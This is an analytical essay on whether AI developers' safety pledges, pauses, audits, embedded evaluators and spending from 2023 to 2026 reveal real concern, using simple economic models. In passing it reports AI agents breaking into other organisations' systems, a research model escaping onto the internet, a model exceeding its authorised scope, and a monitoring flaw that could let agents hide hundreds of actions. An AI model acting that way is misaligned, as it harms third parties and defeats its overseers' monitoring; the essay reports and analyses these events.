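### A fifth of the computing power

OpenAI made a more demanding promise in July 2023, when it set up a team to work on what it called superalignment, the problem of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. It said it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the next four years. Computing power is one of a developer's largest expenses, and OpenAI could not use the team's processors to build or run products.

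Outsiders could not check the promise because OpenAI did not publish how it divided its computing power. The wording was also ambiguous. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power when it promises a safety team a fifth of that amount over four years, and its total then doubles every year. Spread evenly, the 20 units come to 5 a year, which is 5 per cent of the total in the first year and 0.6 per cent in the fourth. The company would have kept its promise, but anyone who expected the team to get a fifth of all its computing power would be badly disappointed.

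The team's members were best placed to notice a breach. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its members to other research groups. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that month, citing several people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. Some of them said nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the figure.

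These accounts came from one side of a dispute, and OpenAI has published no figures to settle it. If they are right, the promise was demanding, but OpenAI lost little by breaking it. OpenAI got the credit in July 2023, when the announcement could help it recruit researchers, and the criticism came ten months later. The criticism might not have come if the team's members had kept quiet. That same month, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the threat after the report.

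### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted AI models into levels by how dangerous they could be and listed the safeguards each level required. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if a model reached a level before that level's safeguards were ready. Its own staff judged which level a model had reached, and its board could change the policy. Breaking the promise might have lost Anthropic the trust of staff and customers who had chosen it for its caution.

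Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relied instead on published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It also said that tests often did not show clearly whether a model had become dangerous, and that perhaps no company could achieve the strongest safeguards alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

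Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, was worried by the loss of fixed thresholds. He told Time that danger might now grow gradually, without any single moment that set off an alarm. Another objection is that a promise to pause matters most when competitors are close behind, because pausing then puts the developer's lead at risk. A developer that withdraws the promise at that point has received credit for the commitment without making the sacrifice it required.

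The revision is consistent with at least three accounts of Anthropic's concern. Suppose that competitors' behaviour offsets part of what a developer achieves, so that each unit of effort prevents only a fraction λ of the harm it used to prevent. Leaving reputation aside, the developer's payoff is

λθa − a²/2,

and it prefers an effort of λθ. If observers see a developer's effort fall from 2 to 1, its concern may still be 2 while λ has fallen from 1 to 0.5. Its concern may have fallen from 2 to 1 while λ has stayed the same. Or its concern may have been 1 all along, and it may have made the greater effort only for as long as its reputation required it.

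Observers can look for evidence in work whose value doesn't depend on competitors. If only λ had changed, the developer would continue such work as before. Anthropic kept publishing risk reports, and METR reviewed several of them, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). This fits Anthropic's explanation but is only weak evidence against the others, because a developer that mainly wanted a good reputation would also keep the visible parts of its policy.

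It also helps if the developer gave its reasons for changing a commitment before it needed them. In its October 2024 version, Anthropic had already warned that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same danger threshold without them. The later change therefore surprised careful readers less than it surprised people who remembered only the promise to pause. But the warning also means the original commitment was weaker than it sounded.

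### Promises with conditions

AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks developers' commitments, recommends that developers openly state the conditions attached to their promises. If people disagree about how dangerous AI is, a developer can promise to take certain precautions if particular warning signs appear. When a precaution would be expensive and ineffective if only one developer took it, a developer can promise to take it once assured that all the others will too. The developer should explain what would count as assurance.

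Making a promise conditional on competitors doing the same lets a concerned developer commit to something that would be pointless to do alone. But it also reduces the expected loss for a developer that doesn't care. Suppose a developer would lose 40 units by pausing, and the chance that all its competitors agree to pause is 5 per cent. A developer that kept an unconditional promise to pause would lose 40 units, while one that kept a conditional promise would lose 2 on average. A developer with no concern would make the conditional promise if the gain to its reputation were worth more than 2 units. Conditional promises are therefore more useful for coordinating developers than for showing which ones are concerned about safety.

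If a developer promises to pause only when it has a significant lead, and it measures that lead itself, it can avoid pausing by claiming that a rival is close. Outsiders can't easily refute this because rivals keep their best models private for months. A condition that an outside body could verify, such as a competitor's signature on a similar agreement, would be harder to evade.

### When breaking a pledge brings a penalty

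*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models pledges that carry penalties. In the model, two teams race to build an AI system. In each round, each team either takes safety precautions, at a cost of c, or skips them and moves s times as fast. The teams also split a small benefit b each round in proportion to their speed. The race takes W rounds at normal speed, and the winner receives a large prize B, which the teams share if they finish together. A team that skips precautions has probability p_r of causing a disaster and losing everything.

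In Han and colleagues' main example, B is 10,000, W is 100, b is 4, c is 1 and s is 1.5. With a 50 per cent risk of disaster, a team's average payoff per round is as follows.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Team is safe | 51.0 | 0.6 |
| Team is unsafe | 76.2 | 38.5 |

Whatever the rival does, a team earns more by skipping precautions, but both would earn more if both were safe. If b and c are small enough to ignore, two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones when

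p_r > 1 − 1/s,

which is 33 per cent here. Teams in the model tend to copy whatever has been more successful for others, and this leads them to adopt precautions of their own accord only when

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s),

or 78 per cent. Between these two values, the teams need some outside reason to be safe.

Han and colleagues then let teams pledge before the race to be safe. The pledge takes effect only if both make it. A team that refuses to pledge may openly skip precautions or take them anyway. A team may also pledge falsely. Honest pledgers keep their word if the other team has pledged too, and some also punish a partner that cheats.

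Punishment slows the cheat by 1, from a speed of 1.5 to 0.5. If punishing slows the honest team by 0.3, from 1 to 0.7, the honest team still goes faster than the cheat, and pledges work well. Teams that pledge and punish become the most common over much of the middle range of risk, while at low risk most teams openly refuse to pledge. If punishing slows the honest team by 1, it stops, and false pledgers can survive in the population. An outside institution can also impose the penalty, with similar results. A smaller penalty makes the teams less safe in the middle range of risk.

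The model supports the view that pledges need penalties for breaking them, and it gives a reason to let developers refuse to pledge. If a developer can refuse without punishment, others can take its refusal as a warning not to rely on it. In 2023, however, refusing to sign would have attracted attention, and breaking a commitment carried no set penalty.

The model leaves out private concern for safety, so teams that keep their pledges don't value safety more than teams that cheat. They follow a strategy that has earned high payoffs, and other teams copy it. A kept pledge therefore reveals a team's strategy but not its motives. The model also assumes that a team always notices when its partner cheats. It counts only the teams' own payoffs, so in a disaster the unsafe team loses its winnings but nobody else is harmed. If the model counted harm to the public, precautions would be worthwhile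 at lower levels of risk.

### Letting evaluators in

Pledges with penalties work only if someone can detect a breach, and in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI made promises that addressed this problem. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company followed its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei wanted all leading developers to do the same so that any later agreement to slow down could be verified, but he did not make Anthropic's promise conditional on theirs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar promise.

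An evaluator can have access to a company without being independent of it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objected to Amodei's suggestion that METR could serve as an evaluator. METR itself had said that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shared offices with some of them. Gyges also argued that METR had too few people for the job and that Anthropic could take away any authority it had. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories set out what would make such evaluations credible. They said that evaluators should control what they publish and have no other significant business with the company they evaluate.

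Anthropic's first choice, the consulting firm Accenture, did not meet the condition about other business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic would pay Accenture directly and already ran a joint business group with it. On 15 October, however, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving access to a team from METR, which would publish its results. The team had six members, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Anthropic's staff could share almost anything with them except user data, legal matters and details of how its models were built. Anthropic could not forbid publication, but it could ask METR to remove information in categories the two had agreed in advance.

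OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that would work at OpenAI for four months and study whether models try to escape control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests.

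Several researchers said this fell well short of what Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If Apollo's team was approached by an employee OpenAI had not cleared in advance, it had to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that such work had no standards yet, that evaluators could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time.

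Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. He thought Goodfire's role looked more like contract work, since its findings were mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The terms he quotes give Apollo some protection. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

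The evaluators' right to publish the terms of their access makes this promise easier to check than the 2023 promise about computing power, which only OpenAI's employees could verify. In 2026 critics were comparing those terms with Altman's words within days. Any breach was likely to be discovered, although the only immediate consequence for OpenAI was criticism.

Employees remain an important source for evaluators, and their position is less secure. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If so, evaluators may learn less from the interviews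 they are allowed to hold.

OpenAI's narrower access doesn't show that it cares less about safety than Anthropic, because a concerned developer might also limit what outsiders see while it works out how to protect secrets. The decision to admit evaluators is also weak evidence of concern at either company, because both were under heavy pressure after their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that California sued OpenAI at about the time of the announcement and accused it of putting growth before safety. Even an indifferent developer would then have had good reason to look careful.

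### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, the companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the results. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding. It sets no penalties, assigns no agency to supervise the companies, and doesn't specify what the auditors must test.

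Like the commitments of 2023, the accord attracted developers with very different policies, so a signature reveals little about any one of them. The accord may even have made stronger promises easier to abandon, because a developer that made one alone can later measure its conduct against the smaller promise that everyone made. OpenAI said that its evaluator programme supported its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz thinks this may be true, but points out that the company didn't mention Altman's earlier promise of access similar to an employee's.

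The administration has since made the accord easier to check. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that its officials met the companies on 3 December and set dates. By 31 December 2026, each company was to have an internal team and an external auditor, and to announce how it would implement its controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies were to have minimum standards for those controls, and each would "aim" to hold a meeting of its board committee. A new government body, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI at about the same time, within 120 days of its creation in early October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

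Anyone can see whether a company has named an auditor by the deadline, so missing it would be embarrassing. Hiring an auditor also costs little for companies of this size, and any company that failed to hire one while the other five did would stand out. Companies with quite different levels of concern can therefore be expected to meet the deadline. Their choices about whom to hire and how much to let the auditor see and publish are more likely to vary with their concern, because they have more freedom there.

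## What AI developers' spending, delays and audits reveal, 2023 to 2026

A developer that holds back a finished model, stops a training run or pays for extra tests gives something up immediately, whether or not it later keeps its promises. Such actions therefore look like better evidence of concern about safety than signing a voluntary accord. The strength of that evidence depends on how much the developer gave up, whether outsiders can check this, and whether a company with no such concern would have done the same to avoid lawsuits, satisfy regulators or keep its customers.

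### The delayed release of Claude

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, applied the theory of costly signals to AI, using the four mechanisms that political scientists had identified for states. For example, large investments in testing facilities are a sunk cost, and continued verification of AI systems is an instalment cost. One of the report's three case studies looked at how OpenAI and Anthropic released their language models.

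According to Anthropic's own account in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to deploy Claude only once the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed. In the meantime, OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and attracted most of the attention.

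CSET argued in a report that Anthropic had made its commitment to safety more credible by giving up revenue to avoid the kind of rushed competition that ChatGPT seemed to set off. It was less impressed by the system card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks, that OpenAI had published with GPT-4. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, was on OpenAI's board at the time, and the New Yorker reported that Sam Altman confronted her about its apparent criticism of the company. Altman evidently cared how outsiders compared the two developers, so OpenAI had some reputation at stake.

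The delay does not fit well with CSET's definition of a costly signal, an action for which the sender is penalised if it backs down, because Anthropic lost revenue while it waited and backing down would have stopped the losses. The best argument for CSET's reading, which doesn't depend on that definition, is that a company that cared only about profit had good reason to release first and would have earned little public credit for keeping a model in the laboratory. One person who discussed Anthropic's plans with Dario Amodei in October 2022 later recalled the impression that the company would build advanced models for research but release only second-best ones. That conversation took place before ChatGPT's release, so if the recollection is accurate, Anthropic did not invent its explanation afterwards.

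The size of the sacrifice is harder to establish, because few people in mid-2022 knew how popular chatbots would become. Suppose a company thought that a chatbot would cost 8 to launch and had a 10 per cent chance of earning 100, and would otherwise earn nothing. Not launching it then meant giving up only 2 on average. Someone looking back after chatbots had become popular would think the company gave up 92. Only the sacrifice a company expects when it makes the decision can be evidence of its motives.

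Commercial reasons could also explain the timing. A commenter on *Anthropic core views on AI safety*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, recalled that Anthropic first deployed Claude about two months after the bankruptcy of FTX, its largest funder, and about a month before Google invested in Anthropic. Anthropic may have released Claude because it needed money, which would explain why the delay ended but not why it began. The model may also not have been ready for customers in 2022. CSET itself warns that not all signals are intentional.

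The story has since become useful to Anthropic. Futurism described it in February 2026 as part of the company's carefully crafted image. This doesn't prove that Anthropic acted for the sake of its reputation, but the company could have foreseen that the story would be worth telling. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, another discussion on the forum, summarises critics' case that Anthropic's leaders gave investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier, then released models that did, such as Claude 3 Opus.

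Outsiders cannot check how good Claude was in the summer of 2022 or what Anthropic's managers expected it to earn, so the delay in releasing it is only some evidence that they cared about a race at the time. It is much weaker evidence about Anthropic's concern today, because the company is now far larger and has released frontier models for years.

Anthropic held back another model in April 2026, and this time outsiders could check more. According to DGI's *The Deferral Trap*, published at the University of Maryland, Anthropic issued a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. It judged the model's hacking abilities too dangerous, so it gave access only to selected technology companies, which could strengthen their defences first. Those companies could confirm that the abilities were real. But a company with no concern for safety would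 also have reasons to withhold such a model, since criminal use could damage its reputation and having built a model too dangerous to release is good publicity.

### Pauses after accidents

In the summer and autumn of 2026, both companies stopped work after their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

| Action | Length or date | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training of its latest models | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models |
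| OpenAI holds back its largest planned training run of the kind | Until 28 August | The same attack |
| Anthropic halts external tests of hacking ability and pauses riskier kinds of training | Several weeks, announced 31 August | Its models' breaches of three organisations during tests |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | A research model's escape onto the internet |
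| OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported 28 September | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

OpenAI described the August pauses in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The length of the September pause comes from OpenAI, as reported in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra.

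An invented example shows why such pauses may reveal little. Suppose that each day of delay costs a developer 1. If it carries on without repairs, there is a 20 per cent chance of another serious incident, which would cost the developer 100 in lawsuits and lost business and do another 100 of harm to other people. A developer that values each unit of that harm at θ is willing to pause for up to

0.2 × (100 + 100θ) days.

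A developer with no concern would pause for up to 20 days, and one with a θ of 1 would pause for up to 40. If the repairs take 11 days, both developers pause and observers can't tell them apart. If the repairs take 30 days, only the concerned developer pauses. If stricter courts raised the developer's own loss from 100 to 300, even the unconcerned developer would pause for up to 60 days. Strong liability therefore makes pauses more common but less informative, which suits anyone who mainly wants fewer accidents.

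Outsiders don't know the chance of another incident or the cost of a day's delay. Computers can do other work while training is paused. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments to find weaknesses. They discovered a flaw in Brotli, a compression tool that much web software uses. The pause cost OpenAI the value of the lost training time minus the value of this work, and OpenAI would have had to repair its defences eventually.

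Outsiders could check some of the work, because Brotli released updated versions and published a record of the flaw. This supports OpenAI's account of what it did during the pause, but doesn't confirm that all the training had stopped. By October, OpenAI had also informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. With that many potential complainants, even a company that cared only about its own interests would have wanted to prevent another escape.

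Anthropic had a similar motive, since its models had broken into real companies during badly configured tests. A second breach from the same cause would have been hard to defend in court. Halting external tests is also an ambiguous sacrifice because, although it removes a danger, it may save money and, while it lasts, reduces what outsiders learn about a model. The pause in riskier training was probably a larger sacrifice, but only Anthropic's staff could see which training had stopped.

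GPT-6.1 Astra may have been the most expensive case, because OpenAI gave up the extra revenue a new model would have earned over the one already on sale. But outsiders can't test the model, so they can't rule out that it was also disappointing in other ways. Exceeding instructions is also a commercial flaw, since a business that asks an agent to tidy its customer records doesn't want it to explore the rest of the network.

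A pause that lasted longer than the repairs required, or that came before any accident, would have been stronger evidence of concern. Neither company seems eager to pause alone. Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's stock-market filing as ruling out a slowdown unless competitors join it.

### What developers spend

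Comparable figures for safety spending would help outsiders more than isolated gestures. Anthropic's October 2026 filing shows how large the company's other financial figures have become. Mint's *Anthropic warns of ‘catastrophic threat to humanity’* reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 and $131.7 billion in cash at the end of June. Most of the $80.7 billion net loss came from a one-off accounting charge.

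According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), Anthropic committed $200 million to working with governments on the effects of AI on the economy and society. It had also agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing power from SpaceXAI, at about $3.1 billion a month once all of it was available. The $200 million would buy about two days of that computing power. The research may be valuable, but an indifferent company with the same resources could afford to make the same commitment just to gain modest goodwill.

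Even a precise safety budget would be hard to interpret, because much safety work also improves the product. In a 2023 essay, Anthropic divides its research into three types. Capabilities research makes models better at tasks in general, alignment capabilities research develops ways to make them helpful, honest and harmless, and alignment science studies whether those methods really work. Anthropic acknowledges a debate over whether training models on human feedback "really" counts as safety research, since it also makes money. If a company spent 60 per cent of its research budget on capabilities, 30 per cent on alignment capabilities and 10 per cent on alignment science, it could accurately report a safety share of 40 per cent, and a critic who counted only alignment science could accurately report 10 per cent.

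American accounting rules require companies to disclose their total spending on research and development but define no category for AI safety. An auditor who approves the accounts therefore does not confirm how much a company budgeted for safety. Measuring safety effort as a share of staff or computing power raises the same difficulty, because somebody has to decide which engineers and processors count towards safety.

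The filing also contains long warnings, which include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and the possibility that new models will develop too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies selling shares normally list a wide range of risks, partly because investors may sue over omissions, so an unconcerned company would have included similar warnings.

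Disclosing a willingness to sacrifice profit would be more informative, because investors might pay less for the shares, and a company that cared only about money would mind this more than one that also cared about harm. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety. An unconcerned company would play this down, but so might a concerned one that believed it needed investors' money to stay at the frontier.

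### Safety that pays for itself

Profit alone can explain some safety spending. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which a provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, all of which, like the provider, care only about profit. A travel agency, for example, might use the model to answer customers, and would lose business or pay a penalty if the chatbot gave someone bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Both the provider and the firms can reduce such accidents by paying for more safety training.

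In the model, accidents add b/s^β to a firm's cost per unit of output. Here s is the amount of safety training behind the firm's version of the model, b is the cost of accidents when s is 1, and β determines how quickly training reduces them. If A is the profit that a firm loses when its unit cost rises by 1, and λ is the price of a unit of training, the firm adds training until another unit saves as much as it costs:

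βbA/s^(β+1) = λ.

Solving for s gives

s = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

If β is 1, bA is 1,600 and λ is 4, each firm wants 20 units of training. Higher fines for accidents would raise b and therefore s, although the formula has no term for concern.

Competition can push firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals, so its own profit rises by more than the industry's. If five firms sell close substitutes (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β is 1, each wants 1.9 times as much safety training as would maximise their joint profits. Having many firms in a market can still reduce safety, because each firm sells less and so gains less from lower costs.

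The provider's incentives are different because its training benefits every firm, but it has to bargain with them for a share of the gain. Suppose its training costs 1 per unit, and n units of it are worth as much to each of five firms as √n units of its own training. Each firm wants 20 units in total and can buy further training of its own at 4 per unit.

| Provider's training | Worth to each firm | Each firm's own training | Total cost |
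|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 15 | 325 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 300 |

If the provider spent 100 on training instead of 25, the firms would save a total of 100. But if bargaining gives the provider only half of that saving, it would receive 50 for spending an extra 75, so it stays at 25. The firms make up the difference, which keeps their customers equally safe but at a higher total cost.

Observers have to subtract this commercial effort before they can infer concern. In the safety-spending example, suppose each unit of effort earns the developer a profit of π, regardless of what others think of its motives. Without reputational incentives, a developer with concern θ chooses an effort of θ + π. A developer with a concern of 2 and no commercial gain makes the same effort as one with a concern of 1 that earns 1 per unit. If π varies between developers and observers can't see it, effort becomes less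 informative about concern, as it does when reputational stakes are hidden.

Tsoy's model covers frequent, minor errors that training on more examples can reduce, and it explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. Customers notice a rude or unreliable chatbot, but few would pay extra to make a rare disaster slightly less likely for everybody. The profit motive therefore explains work on everyday reliability better than it explains research on dangers that only future models may pose. Paying for that research is better evidence of a developer's concern, unless courts, regulators or the researchers it wants to hire reward that work too.

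### What an audit can settle

Much of the doubt in these cases comes from having to take the developer's word. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that when sellers can keep quiet but can't lie, and disclosure costs nothing, all but the worst have reason to disclose their quality. Suppose that developers' safety practices deserve scores from 1 to 5, all equally common, and that any developer can prove its score at no cost. If none did, observers would assume that each had the average score, 3, so developers with a 4 or a 5 would benefit from publishing. Observers would then assume that the silent ones had a 2, the average of 1, 2 and 3, so those with a 3 would publish too. That would lower the average of the rest to 1.5, and those with a 2 would follow. Only developers with a 1 would have no reason to publish, so observers could infer their score from their silence.

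Economists call this process unravelling. It can stop early if publishing harms the developer. If publishing lowers its payoff by 0.8, a developer with a score of 2 would end up with 1.2 by publishing and 1.5 by staying silent, so it stays silent. The harm might be the risk of showing attackers where the defences are weak. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* mentions this tension between transparency and security as a drawback of costly signals.

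Unravelling also stops if a silent developer might have no evidence. Suppose publishing is again free, but only half of developers have measured their practices. Those with a score of 1 or 2 can then hide among the developers that haven't, and observers credit silent developers with an average score of 2.57. An audit open to everyone removes the excuse of having no evidence, so refusing one looks worse than publishing nothing.

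Rosenstock uses the word "fakeability" for how easily a company can send a signal without doing what the signal stands for. Audits reduce fakeability only for what the auditor can check. In October 2026 METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The review was good evidence that the weaknesses had existed. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's word for them.

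Even a perfect audit verifies a developer's effort, not its concern about safety. If a less concerned developer makes the same effort as a more concerned one because it has more reputation to lose, an auditor would give both the same certificate.

An auditor can better judge how much a developer privately cares about safety by examining work the developer never expected anyone to see, such as repairs to dangerous faults that no customer had noticed. This works best with records from before the developer knew an audit was coming. After that, a company with a large reputational stake has a reason to do more of this work because auditors may see it, even if its concern has not changed. Auditing such work can still stop developers from neglecting it in favour of what the public sees.

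### Warnings that rivals do not believe

Developers' warnings about AI meet the same suspicion as their safety spending. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) observes that AI companies have spent years warning that their technology could become extraordinarily dangerous while the business of building it grew enormously. A warning may be sincere, but it may also help a company slow its competitors.

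*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, studies the effects of this suspicion. In the model, two competing AI labs each have a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence. If a lab discloses selectively to make a danger look worse, the other may stop trusting shared evidence altogether. A warning is most credible when the lab receiving it is close to being able to verify it independently.

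An invented calculation shows how good the checks may have to be. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a new technique is seriously dangerous. An honest lab warns its rival only if the danger is real, while a manipulative lab always warns. The rival thinks the lab is equally likely to be honest or manipulative, and will act only if it thinks the chance of danger is at least 40 per cent.

| Share of false warnings that the rival can detect | Chance of danger after a warning that passes the check |
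|---|---|
| None | 18% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 67% | 40% |
| 90% | 69% |

The rival ignores the warning unless it can detect at least two-thirds of false warnings. An honest lab can't solve this by making its warning more dramatic, because a manipulative lab would do the same.

The paper also finds that labs may demand too much evidence before they act because they fear losing their place in the race, a problem it calls a hysteresis trap. If the rival in the example would act only at 80 per cent, even a warning that passes the most thorough check in the table would change nothing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about a small disaster that everyone can see. In its model, such a disaster makes developers more worried but has little effect on the race unless it also changes what they gain from winning. Developers may even speed up if they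 think they are safer than their rivals, so haste does not prove that a developer lacks concern.

In September 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected a pause on the grounds that China would not join it, according to Axios. Verification could weaken that argument without showing that anyone has good motives. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a model in which firms that trust each other little always race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster. But if firms can detect cheating quickly enough, an agreement to stop is self-enforcing. For example, if a firm gains 10 a month by secretly resuming work, and loses 40 when discovered because its rivals resume too, it benefits from cheating only if the cheating goes unnoticed for more than four months.

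### When the law requires an audit

Many of these checks are still voluntary, but an Illinois law will require annual audits from 2028. Once a safety measure is compulsory, taking it shows only that a developer obeys the law. Developers who are concerned about safety then have to do more than the law requires to show their concern.

The safety-spending example shows how much more. With two levels of concern, 1 and 2, and a reputational stake of 1, suppose that the law requires an effort of at least r. If r is above 1, the less concerned developer does exactly what the law requires. To deter it from imitating the more concerned developer, the extra effort must cost it at least 1, the value of a better reputation:

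(a − 1)²/2 − (r − 1)²/2 ≥ 1.

| Legal minimum r | Less concerned developer | More concerned developer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 2.41 | 1.41 |
| 1.5 | 1.50 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.73 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 3.45 | 0.45 |

A minimum below 1 has no effect, because both developers already exceed it. Tsoy finds that a required safety level has no effect if it is below what the market already produces, and that a very strict one may drive the provider out of business. A minimum between these extremes makes both developers do more, although it directly binds only one of them. The difference in their effort shrinks because the less concerned developer minds each further unit of effort more, so a smaller excess is enough to deter it. If observers could measure effort only to the nearest whole unit, they would see no difference at a minimum of 3.

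The example assumes that developers can visibly exceed the requirement by any amount. A developer that has only the required audit does not exceed it, but it could hire an auditor more often, allow a wider investigation or publish the results in full. These choices could still reveal something about its concern if less concerned developers found them more burdensome. Rosenstock points out that the meaning of a signal can change over time. A developer that volunteers for an audit in 2026 does something its rivals can refuse to do, but from 2028 the same audit may show only that the developer is subject to Illinois law.
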